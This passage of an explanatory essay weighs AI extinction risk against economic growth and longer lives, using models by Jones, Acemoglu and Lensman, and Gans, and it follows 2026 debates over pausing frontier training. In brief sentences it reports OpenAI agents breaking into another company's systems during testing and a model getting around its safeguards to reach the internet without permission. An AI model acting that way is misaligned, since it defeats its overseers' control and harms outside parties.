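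| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Society stops when v reaches 10, because the 1% annual risk times 10 equals the 10% growth rate. Under log utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today's, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With a risk aversion of 2, v is 7 times relative consumption, minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57, times today's.

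The gambles in the table are worth less than they look. Under log utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction and a two-in-three chance of being 55 times richer is worth about as much as a safe doubling of consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, the best available gamble is worth only as much as a safe 9% rise in consumption, which ordinary growth of 2% a year would produce in a little over four years.

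Jones's simplest model has no growth without AI. Tom Houlden's Effective Altruism Forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds 2% yearly growth when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and the same 10% growth and 1% risk, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. With higher risk aversion, it falls to zero. The change makes much less difference if AI brings growth of 30% a year.

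People would also accept different levels of risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who lives on half of average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse anything above about 0.8%. Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his research institute, SIEPR, that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI, and that the entrepreneurs who build it may tolerate more risk than the average person, who would share the consequences.

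### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. Jones has a second model for this, in which society either adopts AI permanently or never does. The risk of extinction in this model is a single risk at the moment of adoption, so its figures aren't comparable with the yearly ones above. The largest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. For a risk aversion of 2, his assumptions give:

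| Scenario | Welfare if people survive | Largest acceptable one-time risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | |
| AI with 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI with infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI with 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |

Even infinite wealth adds little, because with this risk aversion the utility of a year of life can never exceed 7, and for the average American it is already 6. The utility from extra years of life has no such limit. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people who stand to gain that much life should accept a larger chance of losing what they have.

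The 29% depends on contestable assumptions. Births stay constant in the model, so lower mortality means a larger population, and Jones counts the extra people as a benefit. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view would lead to lower limits. The discount rate also matters. When Jones gives the future almost as much weight as the present, the largest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls to about 3% if lifespans stay the same but rises to 91% if they double.

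Perhaps the most important assumption is that society must choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people could have nearly the same cures five years later at a much lower risk, they would have no reason to accept a 29% risk now. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, the economists Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry showed that postponing an irreversible decision can be better than making it now, even when its expected value is positive. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, which is worth +100, and a 20% chance of being harmful, which is worth −200, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or +40.

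Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits from 100 to 90. If we learn for certain during that year whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90, or +72. If we learn nothing, waiting is worth +32. So waiting is better than going ahead now if a year's research has more than a one-in-five chance of finding the danger, assuming there is one.

Waiting loses its advantage if people can stop using a harmful technology before it does much damage. If they could withdraw it after losing only 10, adopting the technology now would be worth +78, more than waiting a year for perfect research. People who propose a pause should therefore explain what they expect to learn from it, and opponents should explain how they would undo the damage.

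### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman extend this reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Some of the sectors that switched then can't switch back, so the damage there continues.

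Nobody knows at first whether the flaw exists, but the longer people go without a disaster, the less likely it becomes. In the example that Acemoglu and Lensman work through, the initial probability is 20%, and a flaw would take 20 years to show itself on average. After 20 quiet years the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector should switch once

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

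The right-hand side shrinks as years pass without a disaster. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should therefore adopt the new technology early, and the most sensitive sectors should adopt it last. If every sector switched at once, a disaster would leave many of them unable to switch back. In the example, each sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

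If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows along with the technology's power, as it might if people used AI to produce disinformation. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times the first year's damage, or 1/(0.04 − 0.026). At 3.8% growth, it adds up to 500 times. The benefits grow faster too, but a sector that waits a few more years can still get most of them, while a sector already stuck with the damage can't get rid of it by waiting.

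In the abstract of the published version (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman limit the result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. In the early years, faster improvement can also speed up the best path of adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. They assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

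They also find that firms left to themselves tend to adopt the new technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record elsewhere.

### Learning by using

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people can learn about harms by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". Lab learning works fairly well for drugs, but nobody can find out in a laboratory how schools will change once every pupil has a chatbot. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, also gives misinformation and the replacement of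 workers as examples. If people discover harm only through use, a delay postpones the discovery as well as the benefits.

In Gans's model there are two periods, and the more widely people use the technology in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose each period of full use brings a benefit of 1, a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% of the first. The best amount of use in the first period is then:

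| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning by using, reversible | Learning by using, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |

(These figures come directly from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, because the formulas it prints for the solutions contain slips in the algebra.)

If the chance of harm is 35%, a planner should accept an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe, but only if the planner can reverse course. When use is irreversible, an optimist and a mild pessimist both do best with a partial rollout, so the chance to learn makes the optimist more cautious and can make the pessimist bolder.

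Acemoglu and Lensman agree that early adoption may speed up learning, but leave this for future work. The right model depends on the type of harm. Gans is mainly concerned with jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, and largely sets aside catastrophic risks. Using AI tutors is a good way to find out whether they make pupils lazy, but nobody could learn about extinction by experiencing it. People could still learn from smaller failures if those came first.

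The incidents of July 2026 make the two kinds of learning harder to separate. OpenAI was testing its agents, which is lab learning, when they broke into another company's systems. Testing agents that can get out of the laboratory carries some of the same risk as using them.

### The costs of delay

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people die while they wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still argues for slowing down.

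A rough calculation shows how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve the death rate, as in Jones's hopeful case, a year's delay would lead to around 30 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would save about as many lives in expectation. On this count, a one-year pause would easily be worth it if it cut the risk from 5% to 4%, but not if it cut it only to 4.9%. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for a pause, as does doubting that AI would halve the death rate.

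Houlden tried a similar calculation with Jones's model. He assumed that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and that a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only when risk aversion was low, and then only with the larger cut or a low discount rate. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by about 3%, and in other cases lowered it by around 0.4%. More cautious people gained less from the pause because they would run the AI only briefly anyway, which leaves less risk to reduce. The results depend heavily on how much safety work people can do in six months, which nobody knows.

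Rivals may also carry on while others wait. Suppose a careful company would build a dangerous system with a 2% risk of disaster, and a pause would lower this to 1%. A careless rival would build it with a 5% risk. If the pause gives the rival a 40% chance of building it first, the overall risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%, which is higher than the 2% risk without a pause. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of building it first is below 25%.

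Scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The article contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments with DNA, with the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The argument for racing against careless rivals is easy to abuse, because every company can call the others careless. It justifies racing only for someone who really is safer and would stay ahead.

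### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form, which says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage shouldn't put off cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners agreed in 1998, contains a stronger form. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity.

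Critics of the weak form say it is nearly empty. Hardly anyone thinks governments should wait for certainty, and governments must still do the whole calculation to decide which measures are "cost-effective". Even so, the weak form would have been a useful reply to the officials who demanded more proof about asbestos and leaded petrol.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong form of the precautionary principle, argues that it forbids every option. A ban on a new medicine threatens the health of people who need it, so the principle would rule out both the medicine and the ban. People escape the contradiction only by overlooking one set of risks, usually the more familiar set. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) similarly notes that regulation can cause harm and that companies may find ways around it. It recommends that regulators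 start with provisional rules, revise them on a schedule as they learn, and plan separately for extreme scenarios before any sign of them appears.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower version. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the worst case of the other options is unacceptable. AI probably meets the first condition, and extinction clearly meets the third. Whether AI meets the second is disputed, because it depends on what the gains are. If AI mainly brings more income, someone with a risk aversion of 2 or more should care fairly little about it. If AI would let people live twice as long, they should care a lot, and Gardiner's rule would not apply.

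### The choice in 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes policymakers' problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government may lock in rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to harm if it waits for strong evidence. The dilemma is hardest where Gans is right, because much of the evidence arrives only after people have started using the technology.

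Companies have tried to get around this by deciding in advance what they will do if a model has a dangerous ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. Such commitments let people disagree about the probability of danger and still agree on a response. But they depend on tests detecting the ability in time, and on companies keeping their promises when that becomes expensive, even though each company can rewrite its own thresholds.

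In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for slower progress even without a specific trigger, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

President Trump did not. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. Garekar thought Congress was too divided to act and major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. In terms of the careless-rival example, Trump and Amodei disagree about how much a slowdown would help China and how much danger it would remove. Amodei's answer to China includes strict limits on AI chip exports, which would make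 it easier for American companies to wait.

AI development slowed little at first. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

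On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

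The delay is real, but smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than a hundred other employees, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, so it now has shareholders who may object to a longer delay.

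Amodei wants the law to require much more than Anthropic has taken on voluntarily. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. If a new generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, while a 90-day wait could lengthen it by about half. He also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no figures for the thresholds.

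In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the size of the risk. This is a fair criticism of how people often use models like Jones's. If a safeguard cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the right decision changes from never starting to starting. But a decision-maker still needs an estimate of the remaining risk, and Amodei's claim that the right choices can make it very small doesn't provide one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligent ones.

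### A worked table

Jones's rule uses a yearly risk, but forecasters usually give a total. The more worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave a median estimate of 20% by 2100. Spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, that is about 0.3% a year. The rule multiplies this by 6, so running the AI would be justified if it added more than 1.8% a year to growth. If the whole 20% falls within a single decade, the risk is 2.2% a year, and the extra growth would have to be just over 13%. People who agree on the 20% can therefore disagree about the policy because they expect the danger at different times.

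Reversibility can enter the same rule. Suppose that people catch and undo some failures before they become disasters, at little cost. Society should then start if

extra growth > 6 × yearly chance of a serious failure × share of failures that nobody could undo

| Extra growth | Yearly chance of failure | Share nobody could undo | Growth needed | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
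| 10% | 1% | All | 6% | Start | A chance of failure above 1.7% |
| 10% | 2% | All | 12% | Don't start | Being able to undo one failure in five |
| 10% | 2% | Half | 6% | Start | Being unable to undo five failures in six |
| 3% | 1% | All | 6% | Don't start | Growth above 6% |
| 3% | 1% | A quarter | 1.5% | Start | Being unable to undo half of failures |
| 30% | 10% | All | 60% | Don't start | A chance of failure below 5% |

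With 10% growth and a 2% chance of failure, the choice depends on whether people can undo failures, so it makes more sense to spend money on ways to switch AI systems off than on a more precise growth forecast. If growth is only 3% and nobody can undo a failure, better evidence about the economic benefits could determine the choice.

Risk aversion does not appear in the table because it affects how long to continue, not whether to start. The 6 does affect whether to start, and it comes from what Americans pay to reduce risks to their own lives. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone would use 12 instead. That changes both "start" results at 10% growth to "don't start", and the one "start" result at 3% growth only breaks even.
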